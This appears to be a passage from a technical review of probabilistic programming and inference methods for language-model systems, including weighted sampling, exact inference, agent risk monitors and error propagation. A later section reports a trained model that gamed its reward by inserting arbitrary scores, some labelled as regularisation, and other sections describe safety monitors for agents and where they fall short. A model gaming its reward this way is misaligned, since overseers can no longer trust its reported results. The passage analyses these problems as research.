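Each run keeps a running score, and `factor` adds a number to it. The scores are logarithms, so adding $\log 0.5$ halves the run's weight, and adding minus infinity deletes the run. The judge is a further model call that is supposed to reply "true" or "false". Its score uses only the probabilities of those two words:

$$s = \log \frac{p_{\text{true}}}{p_{\text{true}} + p_{\text{false}}}.$$

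If the judge gives "true" a probability of 0.6 and "false" 0.2, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.75. The penalty for errors and warnings comes from flake8, a Python linter.

The formal definition has two levels. The lower level, the *weighted sampler*, executes the program once. It samples a reply at each model call, adds the reply to the conversation, updates the score at each `factor`, and finishes with a value $v_i$ and a total score $s_i$. The upper level, the *ideal semantics*, defines the program's meaning as the result of infinitely many such executions:

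$$P(v) = \lim_{N \to \infty} \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}\, \mathbf{1}[v_i = v]}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i}}.$$

By the law of large numbers, this limit is the posterior defined by $p(\tau)$ and $w(\tau) = e^{s(\tau)}$, if $Z$ is positive and finite.

PPDL's inference engines approximate the limit with a finite number of runs. Stopping at $N$ runs gives importance sampling, and ignoring the scores gives majority voting. The third engine is a particle filter that resamples at every `factor`. A developer switches engines by changing a setting. In the ordinary Python versions that the paper prints for comparison, switching from importance sampling to particle filtering requires splitting one loop into two and adding a resampling step between them.

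### Five runs of a small programming task

The paper's example asks for a function that computes the $n$th centered hexagonal number, the number of dots in a hexagonal pattern built up in rings. The prompt includes a test: the tenth number should be 271. Five runs with importance sampling gave this distribution:

| Function returned | Value for n = 10 | Runs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3n(n + 1) | 331 | 3 | 0.00005 |
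| 1 + 3n(n − 1) | 271 | 1 | 0.99988 |
| 1 + 6(n(n + 1)) / 2 | 331 | 1 | 0.00007 |

A majority vote returns the function in the first row, which is wrong. Weighting selects the right function, even though only one run found it, because the wrong runs scored far lower.

The first and third rows are the same function, since half of 6 is 3. PPDL lists them separately because it compares the text of the results and does not group them by meaning. Four of the five runs therefore produced the same wrong function, and a vote that counted the two rows together would have chosen it by 4 to 1.

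The figure of 0.99988 depends on how extreme the scores are, so it would be a mistake to read it as the chance that the answer is right. With the scores from the help desk's check, 0.9 for the right function and 0.3 for each wrong one, the same five runs would have given the right function a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 4 × 0.3), or 0.43.

The normalised probability also depends on which five runs were sampled. If each run has a one-in-five chance of finding the right function, as in this sample, all five runs will miss it about a third of the time. Normalising would then give the wrong function a probability of 1, however low its scores.

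The paper's appendix shows that the judge can give a high score to a wrong plan. In another set of five runs, it gave a score of almost exactly 1 to a plan whose printed excerpt contains the wrong formula, $3n(n+1) + 1$. The next call wrote the right function anyway, so the run counted as a success. In an example with the particle filter, only two of five plans survived the first check, and all five final functions were right. These five successes are weaker evidence than five independent ones, because the functions descend from two plans.

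The program also never runs the test given in its own prompt. Calling each function with $n = 10$ and deleting every run that did not return 271 would have removed all four wrong results without a judge.

### Benchmarks and a proof assistant

PPDL's developers tested six models on five benchmarks, with five runs per question and up to 500 questions per benchmark. The code programs ask for a plan and then a solution, and use the same model to judge both. A plain run needs two model calls, while five runs with both judges need 20. The table shows selected results in percent. The last column gives the share of questions that at least one of the five runs answered correctly.

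| Benchmark and model | One run | Majority vote | Importance sampling | Particle filter | Any of five right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Granite 4 Small | 83.8 | 90.4 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 96.1 |
| MBPP, Granite 4 Small | 69.7 | 69.7 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Fever, Llama 4 Maverick | 81.6 | 81.7 | 80.9 | 81.0 | 85.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-120b | 30.3 | 19.5 | 36.1 | 35.8 | 48.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b | 20.8 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 40.2 |

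MBPP and LiveCodeBench are programming tasks, and Fever is the set of true-or-false claims. Importance sampling beat majority voting in at least 20 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, often by a point or two. It also beat the particle filter for five of the six models on GSM8K. The GSM8K program has a single check at the end, so the particle filter had no unfinished work to redirect.

The last row shows that scoring can make a system worse. At least one of the five programs was correct on 40.2% of the problems, but importance sampling returned a correct one on only 8.0%, compared with 20.8% for a single run. This may be partly because of how PPDL compares results. The program returns an empty string when it finds no code in a reply. Two working programs rarely match word for word, but all empty strings match, so the votes or weights of failed runs can add up.

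The developers also built an agent that writes proofs for Rocq, the proof checker formerly named Coq. The agent writes a proof, sends it to Rocq, and adds any error messages to the conversation before trying again. They gave it 244 competition-style problems and a budget of a million tokens for each. A single run that kept repairing its proof solved 72.7 problems on average. Forty parallel runs solved 87.7 without resampling and 95.0 with it. A wrong score can't produce a wrong answer, because Rocq accepts only valid proofs. Scores affect only how the agent uses its tokens. With forty parallel runs, each made about nine attempts before the budget ran out, compared with up to 74 for a single run.

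It is less clear why resampling helped. According to the text of *PPDL*, the score depends on the number of errors in a proof, so resampling favours proofs that are nearly right. But the printed code subtracts 1 for every failed attempt, which would give all unfinished runs equal weights, and resampling would copy and delete them at random. The lead stayed at about seven problems with 10, 20 and 40 particles, which suggests that the experiment used a more informative score than the printed one.

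### Conditioning inside a single call

Each step of a PPDL program is a whole reply. LLaMPPL, the library Lew and colleagues introduced, applies the same algorithms to individual tokens. A LLaMPPL program repeatedly extends a text and adjusts the text's weight. The instruction `sample` draws a token, `condition` deletes a text that violates a requirement, and `observe` forces a particular token into the text and multiplies the weight by the probability the model gave that token.

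In one demonstration, the model had to continue "The Fed says" without using words longer than five letters. Token masking began the word "mortgage" and got stuck at "mortg", which is within the limit but can't be completed as a word of five letters or fewer. The particle filter discarded such texts and found a fluent continuation about buying debt. Another program looks for a sentence that is probable under two different prompts by sampling tokens under one prompt and weighting them by their probability under the other. Sampling from a combination of both prompts targets the same posterior and gave better results with the same number of particles.

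Lew and colleagues observe that the chain-of-thought programs of Dohan and colleagues contain no evidence to condition on, so running them forwards is enough. The paper by Lew and colleagues gives demonstrations but no benchmark scores. LLaMPPL needs the probability of every token, and requesting tokens one at a time from a remote service would cost far too much.

Each task still needs its own LLaMPPL program. In *Self-Steering Language Models*, a larger model, GPT-4o, writes a program that extends and scores the text for a given task, such as writing a sentence of a set length with certain words in certain positions. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, then generates the text under the program's control, with up to 32 particles. If the program crashes, GPT-4o gets the error message and tries again. The table gives the proportion of valid texts and a fluency rating out of 10, which GPT-4o-mini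 assigned.

| Method | Valid sentences | Fluency of sentences | Valid puzzle solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 0.04 | 9.0 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.24 | 9.1 | 0.25 |
| Written program, rejection sampling | 0.11 | 8.6 | 0.25 |
| Written program, importance sampling | 0.87 | 5.3 | 0.38 |
| Written program, particle filter | 0.81 | 5.7 | 0.42 |
| o1 alone | 0.95 | 7.7 | 0.82 |

The puzzles include travel plans and poems with a fixed structure. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, remained ahead on both kinds of task, but the 1B model produced far more valid sentences than the model that wrote its programs. Its sentences were less fluent, because a program can force a required word into the text even where it makes little sense, and 32 particles may not include one in which the word fits.

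More particles sometimes made the results worse. On one task, which required certain words somewhere in the sentence, the success rate fell when the program used more than eight particles. The program resampled after every word, so a text that had just received an improbable required word tended to be replaced by texts that did not yet contain it. Resampling only after every text had received a required word would have made the comparison fair, but GPT-4o tended to write word-by-word steps even when its prompt included an expert's program with better steps.

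### Answers that the system almost never proposes

Rejection sampling did poorly on the sentence tasks because the small model rarely wrote a valid sentence. If it had succeeded 4% of the time on every task, 32 attempts would have included a valid sentence about 73% of the time. The actual figure was 11%, which suggests that a few tasks account for most of the 4% average and that the model almost never succeeds on the others.

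Even with a perfect judge, reweighting cannot help when no run finds the right answer, because there is no correct run to give more weight. If a run finds the right answer with probability $p$, all $N$ runs miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, which is about 90% when $p = 0.001$ and $N = 100$. The same problem makes $C$ large in the bound of Golowich and colleagues. If the posterior gives a particular next step probability 1/2 and the model gives it probability 1/1000, $C$ is at least 500.

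Suppose the fix for a new fault at the help desk is missing from everything the model has read, so all its drafts are wrong. The check still passes 30% of them, so every draft the desk sends is wrong. The posterior doesn't reveal the problem, because its probabilities are normalized to add up to 1. The only warning is the drop in the pass rate, $Z$, from 75.6% to 30%. Systems that filter their output should therefore report $Z$, or an estimate of it, with their results. Importance sampling provides an estimate without extra work, as the average weight.

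Real improvement has to come from better proposals, such as a search that finds the missing document or a prompt that describes the fault. The programs in *Self-Steering Language Models* do this when they force a required word into the text. Particle filtering also helps if each step of the right answer is fairly likely, as in the three-step example, but not if there is a step the model never takes.

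### Scores without a joint distribution

The calculation for "ok" runs is based on a joint distribution that includes the check's error rates, but a score that a developer makes up may not be based on any joint distribution. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) give a test for this in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*. The test adds up $Z$ over every set of data that the program could have observed. If the program describes a joint distribution, each $Z$ is the probability of one possible observation, so the sum is 1. The help desk program passes the test, with 0.756 for "ok" and 0.244 for "not ok".

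Now suppose two parts of the program each apply the check's single verdict. The weights get squared:

$$Z_{\text{ok}} = 0.76 \times 0.9^2 + 0.24 \times 0.3^2 = 0.637,$$

$$Z_{\text{not ok}} = 0.76 \times 0.1^2 + 0.24 \times 0.7^2 = 0.125.$$

The sum is 0.762, so no joint distribution over answers and verdicts could have produced these numbers. Normalising hides the mistake, and the program reports a 96.6% chance that a passing draft is correct, although the evidence is the same single "ok" that supported 90.5%.

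Penalty sizes can be similarly arbitrary. Each linter warning cuts a run's weight to 37% of its value if the penalty subtracts 1 from the log weight, and to 14% if it subtracts 2. Without measurements of how often code with warnings fails, there is no reason to prefer either number, yet the choice affects the final probabilities. PPDL's judge score is better justified because it is the probability that the judge replies "true" when choosing between "true" and "false". How strongly that reply indicates a correct plan depends on the judge's error rates. The paper acknowledges that its factors are imperfect and leaves calibrating their relative weights to future work.

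Made-up scores are more dangerous when a system is optimised to score highly. Karwowski and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write probabilistic programs for three coin flips. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that each program gave to the flips. A probability is at most 1, so a program that reports true probabilities can't earn more than 0. By the fifth training step, both training runs had produced programs whose probabilities for the eight possible outcomes did not add up to 1. The highest rewards reached the cap of 20, which corresponds to a "probability" of 485 million. Every program with a reward above 3 contained an added score, sometimes labelled as regularisation, a normal technique for keeping estimates moderate. Only 106 of about 34,600 valid programs earned a positive reward.

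Their solution is a restricted language that bans arbitrary scores and requires the program to observe each piece of data exactly once. They prove that every program in it passes the test. The ban would remove `factor` from PPDL. A developer could still draw the judge's reply as a random variable and observe that it was "true", but to penalize linter warnings, the developer would need measurements of how often they occur in working and broken code.

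## Exact probability queries on simplified programs

The help desk's figure of 90.5% is exact, whereas programs that call real language models have needed sampling. Exact algorithms for probabilistic programs save work by merging runs that reach the same state. Forty coin flips have about a trillion possible traces, but a program that only counts heads can end in 41 states. Merging helps little when the state contains strings, because two drafts that differ by one word are different states, and a later call that reads the draft can respond differently to each.

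To calculate probabilities exactly, researchers replace the text each step produces with a variable that has only a few possible values, such as one recording whether a summary is right. An algorithm can then answer questions about the simplified program exactly. Whether the answers also hold for the real system depends on what the simplification left out and on where its probabilities came from.

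### Weighted model counting in Copper

Richardson, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, simplify chains of thought in this way. In their language, Copper, each written reasoning step becomes a yes/no variable, and dependencies between steps become `if` statements. Their main example asks whether the members of the band The Police could perform lawful arrests. The model wrote that the members were musicians, that only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests, and that the answer is therefore no. In simplified notation, the program is:

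```
step1 = flip(0.86)
step2 = flip(0.96)
step3 = flip(0.53)
if step1 and step2 and step3: return "no"
otherwise: raise an error
```

The numbers are the probabilities that the model gave to its own steps. Copper translates the program into a Boolean formula, which is a statement built from yes/no variables with "and", "or" and "not". Here the program returns "no" exactly when all three variables are true. *Weighted model counting* then adds up the probabilities of all assignments $\sigma$ of true and false that satisfy a formula $\varphi$:

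$$\text{WMC}(\varphi) = \sum_{\sigma \text{ satisfies } \varphi} \; \prod_i w_i(\sigma),$$

where $w_i(\sigma)$ is $\theta_i$, the probability of variable $i$, if $\sigma$ makes that variable true, and $1 - \theta_i$ if it makes it false. Only one of the eight assignments leads to "no", and its weight is 0.86 × 0.96 × 0.53 = 0.4376. The other seven lead to the error, with a total weight of 0.5624.

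For a query $q$ with evidence $E$, Copper divides two such counts:

$$P(q \mid E) = \frac{\text{WMC}(F \wedge E \wedge q)}{\text{WMC}(F \wedge E)},$$

where $F$ is the formula for the program. If a user observes that the second step holds, for example, the probability of "no" rises to 0.86 × 0.53 = 0.456.

The same encoding works for the help desk, with five variables. One records whether the summary is right. The two later steps need two variables each, because their probabilities depend on the step before. The weights of the assignments in which the check returns "ok" total 0.756, and the weights of those that also have a correct answer total 0.684, so the ratio is again 90.5%.

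Copper compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that computes shared parts only once. Listing every assignment instead would soon become impractical, since 40 variables have about a trillion assignments. For a chain of 40 steps that must all hold, the circuit needs only 39 multiplications. But some formulas have no small circuit, and weighted model counting is intractable in the worst case.

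The circuit also gives each score's sensitivity, the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that score. In the arrest example, the sensitivities are about 0.51, 0.46 and 0.83 for the three steps, so raising the third score by 0.1 would raise the probability of "no" by 0.083. In a plain chain, each sensitivity is the product of the other scores, so the least probable step always has the highest sensitivity. Sensitivities are more informative in programs with branches, where one step can support several answers.

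A user can also keep the program and replace the scores. With the model's stated confidences in its three steps (0.7, 0.9 and 0.8), the probability of "no" becomes 0.504, now slightly higher than that of the error.

Geißler and Winkler (2025), in *Weighted Automata for Exact Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, perform exact inference on variables that can take any whole-number value, not just yes or no. In one example, a tenth of an insurer's customers are high-risk and file two claims on average, while the rest average one. If a customer has filed at least two claims, the method gives the probability that they are high-risk as exactly 2/11. An engineer could use a whole-number variable to represent the number of failed tool calls in a run. The method only covers programs without loops, and their conditions can compare a variable only with a constant.

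### Multiplied scores and the length of a chain

Richardson and colleagues prove that their simplified program can recover a familiar quantity. Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the steps of a trace $T$ that answers the question $Q$. If the score of each step is the model's probability of writing it after the earlier ones, then

$$P(\text{no error}) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(s_j \mid Q, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}) = p(T \mid Q).$$

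The probability of avoiding the error is the probability that the model writes exactly this trace. A second result covers several traces that end in the same answer. If the program allows only one of them to occur, the total of their probabilities is part of the sum over all thoughts.

Multiplication puts long chains at a disadvantage. Suppose two chains have $n_1$ and $n_2$ steps, and let $\bar\ell_1$ and $\bar\ell_2$ be the average logarithms of their step scores. If the first chain has the better average, the product still favours it only when

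$$\frac{n_1}{n_2} < \frac{|\bar\ell_2|}{|\bar\ell_1|}.$$

Richardson and colleagues call this the length confound. Their example is the question of whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car. A single call to a Llama model produced three steps towards "no", with scores of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and two towards "yes", with scores of 0.921 and 0.92. The "no" steps have the better average, but their product is 0.790, compared with 0.847 for "yes". The "no" chain is 1.5 times as long as the "yes" chain, and by the inequality its better average can offset a length ratio of only about 1.05.

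The paper reports that exact inference on this program favours "yes", but the program as printed does not favour it. It returns "no" if the first three steps hold, and tests the two steps for "yes" only if they don't (`elif`). Read as ordinary code, it returns "yes" with probability (1 − 0.790) × 0.847, or 0.178. The paper's formal rules for compiling an `if` statement give the same result.

| Reading of the program | "no" | "yes" |
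|---|---|---|
| As printed, "no" tested first | 0.790 | 0.178 |
| With "yes" tested first | 0.121 | 0.847 |
| Each answer's condition on its own | 0.790 | 0.847 |

The claim matches the last row, which follows an appendix where each chain has its own condition and several conditions can hold at once. The two numbers add up to 1.637, so they cannot be the probabilities of different answers from a program that returns only one. The appendix also describes a version in which only one chain can occur, but these scores would give "neither" a probability of −0.637.

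These scores can add up to more than 1 because they are length-normalised, so they measure the average probability per token. If a ten-token sentence has a score of 0.839, the probability of that exact sentence is only $0.839^{10}$, or 0.17. The result about trace probabilities does not apply to these scores. Length still confounds products of probabilities, but in the program as printed, the order in which the model listed its answers matters more.

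### Probable sentences and true sentences

A more basic problem is that the probability that a model writes a sentence differs from the probability that the sentence is true. If `step1` is false under the first set of scores, that means only that the model wrote something else, perhaps "The Police were a rock band", which supports the answer equally well. Many of the other possible traces also end in "no", so 0.5624 is not the chance that the reasoning fails.

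A false sentence can also have a high score. The second step of the arrest example is false as written, because ordinary citizens in England and many American states can lawfully arrest someone in certain circumstances. It still has the highest score of the three steps, both in the model's probabilities (0.96) and in the model's stated confidences (0.90).

Richardson and colleagues agree that likelihood alone is a poor score, and reply that Copper accepts others, such as stated confidences, feedback from several models or a formula that combines many scores. This makes the choice of score explicit, but exact arithmetic cannot correct a bad score. For example, 0.504 is the probability that all three steps are true only if the stated confidences are accurate and each is conditional on the earlier steps being true. If each confidence describes its own step in isolation, the probability that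 all three are true could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7.

The paper's proposed alternative prompts the model once for several answers, each with a stated confidence followed by the reasoning. The confidences serve as prior probabilities. The program combines the step scores for each answer by averaging their log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, so a longer chain has no automatic disadvantage. In a second kayak example, GPT-4o gave "yes" a confidence of 0.4 and "no" 0.7, and the averaging gives support of 0.65 for "yes" and 0.75 for "no". The paper does not define how the two confidences become a prior. If the program rescales them to add up to 1, "no" has a prior probability of 0.64 and a posterior probability of 0.67, so nearly all of the posterior comes from the confidence the model stated before it wrote any reasoning.

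The paper also proposes measuring robustness by a margin, the smallest change in the scores that would change the output. The arrest example with stated confidences is fragile, because lowering the third confidence from 0.80 to 0.79 makes the error more probable than "no". Richardson and colleagues describe this work as ongoing. They report that the programs with priors have larger margins than those based on likelihood alone, but give no figures or accuracy results. Even a large margin would not show that an answer is right, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer at every step.

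### Random digits and operators in generated code

Copper reduces a whole sentence to one yes/no variable, whereas Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, keep almost all of the text and make a few tokens random. They start with code that a model has written to solve a problem. Using the token probabilities that the model computed while writing the code, which software normally discards, they turn digits and operators into random variables. They then draw variants of the program without calling the model again.

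One example concerns the ages of four children. Amy is two years younger than Corey, but the model's program added two to Corey's age. Since the model had also given some probability to a minus sign at that position, one variant of the program subtracted two and got the right answer.

They tested this with Qwen2.5 Coder models on GSM8K and on CRUXEval, where the task is to find an input that makes a given function return a given output. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

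| Benchmark and model size | One program | One program and five variants | Five programs | Five programs and five variants of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 24.9 | 28.5 | 42.5 | 49.1 |
| GSM8K, 7 billion | 82.7 | 84.8 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| CRUXEval, 0.5 billion | 30.9 | 37.4 | 46.1 | 53.1 |
| CRUXEval, 7 billion | 57.1 | 60.6 | 73.4 | 76.9 |

The variants help in every row and require almost no extra resources, but each helps much less than a new program. On GSM8K, the smallest model solved 42.5% of problems with five programs of its own and 28.5% with one program and five variants.

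The GSM8K scores are also higher than a user could expect in practice, because the software picks the best candidate by comparing each one with the true answer, so a problem counts as solved if at least one candidate is right. Some of the gain would probably remain if the digits were random guesses, since extra guesses at a small whole number sometimes succeed. CRUXEval is a better test, because anyone can check a candidate by running the function. For that benchmark, Garg and colleagues also allowed variants to skip parts of the text, for example by closing a list early.

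The variants provably follow the model's own distribution over programs if the later tokens do not depend on the ones that changed. Code often violates this condition. Suppose a model writes a plotting program in which two lists both have length 100 with probability 0.9 and both have length 200 with probability 0.1. Changing the first length alone can give lists of length 200 and 100, a combination the model would never write. The experiments also deliberately exclude the original program from the variants, so the variants would not follow the model's distribution even if the condition held.

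Garg and colleagues change only parts of the code that fit in a single token. A longer expression can be split into tokens in many ways, and they cite a proof that computing its total probability is intractable in general. The variants can therefore correct a wrong digit or sign, but not a mistake in the program's overall approach.

### Risk bounds without independence

Multiplying the probabilities of separate events assumes that the events are independent, which can be dangerous in security. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) avoids this assumption by computing the highest risk consistent with the known probabilities. The paper's software monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out.

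In the main example, an agent redacts sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combined file to an outside company. A classifier gives file A a 0.9 probability of containing sensitive data and file B a probability of 0.2. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The monitor records only whether each file is sensitive, not its wording, using a rule for each command. A redacted file is sensitive if the original was sensitive and the tool failed, and a combined file is sensitive if either part was.

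If the three events are independent, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file with probability

$$0.09 + 0.2 - 0.09 \times 0.2 = 0.272.$$

But the tool might fail only on files that contain sensitive data, which would raise the first number to 0.1. Those failures might also never coincide with file B being sensitive, so the worst case is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks any action with a risk of 0.3 or more would allow this one if it assumed independence but block it if it assumed the worst case.

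The exact worst case requires a search over all joint distributions that match the given probabilities, and the size of this problem grows exponentially with the number of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore keep only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the resulting bound, $R_{\text{SDP}}$, is never below the true worst case $R^*$:

$$R^* \le R_{\text{SDP}}.$$

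The monitor may block a safe action, but it will never allow one whose worst-case risk is above the limit, provided that its rules and failure rates are right. The rules must describe every command correctly, which is hard when an agent writes and runs its own scripts. If a redaction tool makes no mistakes in 100 tests, the paper's formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on its failure rate, at the 95% confidence level. That bound holds for files similar to the test files, and the paper assumes that attackers cannot make the tool fail more often.

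In tests on 197 command-line tasks, with risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%, the monitor blocked exactly the actions whose worst-case risk was above the limit. It took about 0.2 seconds on average. A baseline that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of these actions, but it drew each input probability at random from the range the classifier allowed. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues gave it the top of each range, it caught 83% to 96%, so a large part of its shortfall came from the random draws rather than from assuming independence.

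The experiment shows that the faster bound closely matches the exact one, but it does not measure how many leaks the monitor would prevent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier ranges and redaction failure rates at random, and left out tasks too large for the exact calculation. They counted an action as a violation if the exact worst-case risk was above the limit, whether or not any data would have leaked.

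Worst-case bounds also become less useful in long runs. If an agent combines 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst case is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so the monitor would block the action at any limit. If the files were independently sensitive, the risk would be 64%. Knowing how the events are related can lower the bound. For example, if the 20 files are copies of one document, they are either all sensitive or all harmless, so the risk is 5%.

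### Agents as Markov chains

A *Markov chain* can describe an agent that retries, which a fixed list of yes/no variables can't. The chain has a finite set of states, and the probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state.

Suppose the help desk writes a new draft whenever the check returns "not ok". Each attempt sends a correct answer with probability 0.684, sends an incorrect one with probability 0.072, and returns to drafting with probability 0.244. Let $x$ be the probability that the desk eventually sends an incorrect answer. Then

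$$x = 0.072 + 0.244\,x, \qquad x = \frac{0.072}{0.756} \approx 0.095.$$

One equation covers runs of every length. A *probabilistic model checker*, such as PRISM, solves such equations for chains with many states. Engineers write their questions in PCTL, a formal notation that can also limit the number of steps. For example, the probability of sending an incorrect answer within three attempts is 0.094.

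Few researchers have applied this to agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, includes only one study of probabilistic safety and none that uses PRISM-style checking on agents' plans. One possible requirement it gives is that the probability of an agent accessing data without authentication be below 0.01. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) instead applies the technique to a language model's output, using a Markov chain written in PRISM's language.

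For an agent, someone first has to choose the states and estimate the probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents a method that does both from recorded runs. It groups similar steps into states, such as "plan" or "tool result", and counts how often each state follows another. If the matrix $Q$ contains the probabilities of moving between states before the run ends, then

$$N = (I - Q)^{-1}$$

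gives the expected number of visits to each state, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The help desk has one such state, with $Q = 0.244$, so $N = 1.32$. This is the average number of attempts that rejection sampling needed.

The main assumption is that the next step depends only on the current state. The earlier retry loop, in which each failure halved the chance of success, violates this assumption. A chain with a single "retrying" state would use an average success rate and predict that every run eventually finishes, although a fifth of the runs never do. The method therefore tests whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the prediction of the next, and compares predicted and observed times to success. A user whose traces fail these tests should not rely on the chain.

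In a test on seven simulated agent frameworks, the method estimated a chain from half of the runs and predicted the success rate after each number of steps in the other half to within 5.3 percentage points. The test did not use traces from real coding and customer-service benchmarks, which are left for future work, so it does not show whether a small chain can describe agents whose calls read the whole conversation.

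*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a chain to monitor an agent while it runs. Experts choose yes/no descriptions of the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. The software estimates the transition probabilities from recorded runs. In one state, for example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 observed transitions, or about 17%. During a new run, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state and intervenes if this falls below a chosen threshold.

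In household tasks, prompting the agent again at that point reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completions. Stopping the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was prompted again. In driving simulations, the monitor warned up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

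Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also analyse how many runs the software needs to estimate the probabilities within a chosen error. More runs cannot correct for states that omit information a safety rule depends on. One of their rules is that the robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the states record the stove and the robot's location but not the time, the monitor computes the same risk when the robot has been away for one minute as when it has been away for nine. The estimates also apply only to an agent that behaves as it did in the recorded runs, so a new model or prompt would require new data.

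## How errors combine along a chain

The calculations so far took the step probabilities as given, such as the 0.8 for a correct summary. For a real component, an engineer has to measure them by running the component many times on the same input and counting the correct outputs. Their effect on the whole system depends on whether later steps correct earlier mistakes and whether repeated calls make the same mistake.

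### Measuring one component

Baldonado, Bonomo-Braberman and Braberman (2025), in *Towards a Probabilistic Framework for Analyzing and Improving LLM-Enabled Software*, call such a component a *transference model*. It turns an input $i$ into an output $o$ with probability $T(i, o)$, using one or more model calls and possibly tools and retries. To estimate these probabilities, they run the component repeatedly and sort its outputs into meaning classes. The share of runs in each class approximates the probability of that class.

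The test task was to turn English descriptions of 62 small textbook programs into formal specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A specification states what must hold before the program runs (preconditions) and afterwards (postconditions). Specifications that look different can be logically equivalent, so a logic solver helped group the equivalent ones. The component used Gemini 1.5 Flash and ran 30 times on each description.

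Baldonado and colleagues call a distribution *aligned* if its largest class is correct, and *concentrated* if that class contains at least half the runs. Errors are most dangerous when they are concentrated, because someone who asks again to check an answer will usually get the same wrong one. The table shows the results before and after a redesign.

| Largest class | Original component | After the redesign |
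|---|---|---|
| Correct, at least half of the runs | 46 | 57 |
| Correct, less than half | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong, at least half of the runs | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong, less than half | 7 | 2 |

An error shared by the largest class of specifications prompted the redesign. A search program was supposed to return the position of the first occurrence of a value, but these specifications left out the word "first". The model had written this condition in another context, so the researchers suspected that it could not identify and formalise every requirement in one step. They therefore separated the preconditions from the postconditions in the description before the model formalised them.

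The redesign worked on these tasks, but Baldonado and colleagues tested it on the same 62 descriptions that had inspired it, so the gain would probably be smaller on new descriptions. They do not claim that the result generalises. All six of the original concentrated errors disappeared, but two new ones appeared in tasks whose wrong answers used to vary and were now consistent. The paper reports 14 misaligned tasks, which is probably a slip, because its first table shows 13 and the columns in its breakdown of mistakes also add up to 13.

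Thirty runs also leave some uncertainty about each task. If the component writes a correct specification 5% of the time, there is about a one-in-five chance that all 30 runs will fail, and the component will then seem unable to solve the task.

### Multiplying step accuracies

Suppose a chain has ten steps and each one succeeds with probability 0.98. If the failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds with probability

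$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.817.$$

The *union bound* adds up the failure probabilities instead, like the worst-case calculation for the combined files, and does not assume independence. If step $i$ fails with probability $\delta_i$, then

$$P(\text{at least one step fails}) \le \sum_i \delta_i = 10 \times 0.02 = 0.20,$$

so the chain succeeds at least 80% of the time. The two numbers are close because failures are rare and seldom coincide by chance.

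Both calculations count a run as a failure if any step fails. For the help desk, multiplying the first two accuracies gives 0.72, but the total is 0.76 when runs that recover from a wrong summary are included.

Recoveries matter more as a chain gets longer. Let $r_t$ be the probability that the text is right after $t$ steps that all behave like the drafting step, keeping right text right with probability 0.9 and repairing wrong text with probability 0.2. Then

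$$r_{t+1} = 0.9\, r_t + 0.2\,(1 - r_t).$$

Starting from 0.8, the accuracy after ten such steps is 0.67, and it never falls below two thirds. Multiplying the accuracies would give 0.28. To predict the accuracy of a long chain, an engineer therefore needs to measure how often each step recovers from a bad input as well as how often it handles a good one correctly.

The drafting step's accuracy also depends on the summaries it is tested on. It scores 0.9 on correct summaries and 0.76 on the summaries that the first call actually writes. A team that tests each component on correct inputs would measure 0.9 and expect the system to perform better than it does.

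In the blog post *Assigning semantic meaning to probabilistic programs*, Nicolini distinguishes AND structures, where every step must be right, from OR structures, where one correct branch is enough. Nicolini uses the union bound to argue that splitting up a task helps when it replaces one hard judgment with many smaller ones, each slightly better than chance, but the bound alone does not support this. Ten independent judgments that are each right 55% of the time will all be right in only about one run in 400. Raising each judgment to 98% accuracy by majority vote would take more than 400 independent votes per judgment, and repeated calls to a model are rarely that independent.

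### How many votes are independent?

Suppose a system asks the same question $K$ times. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is correct and $\rho$ the correlation between the correctness of any two answers. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the share of correct answers,

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big).$$

Independent answers would give $p(1-p)/K$, so the $K$ answers are worth as much as

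$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $K = 20$ and $\rho = 0.3$, this is 20 / 6.7, or about 3. More calls can't raise it above $1/\rho$, which is 3.3 here.

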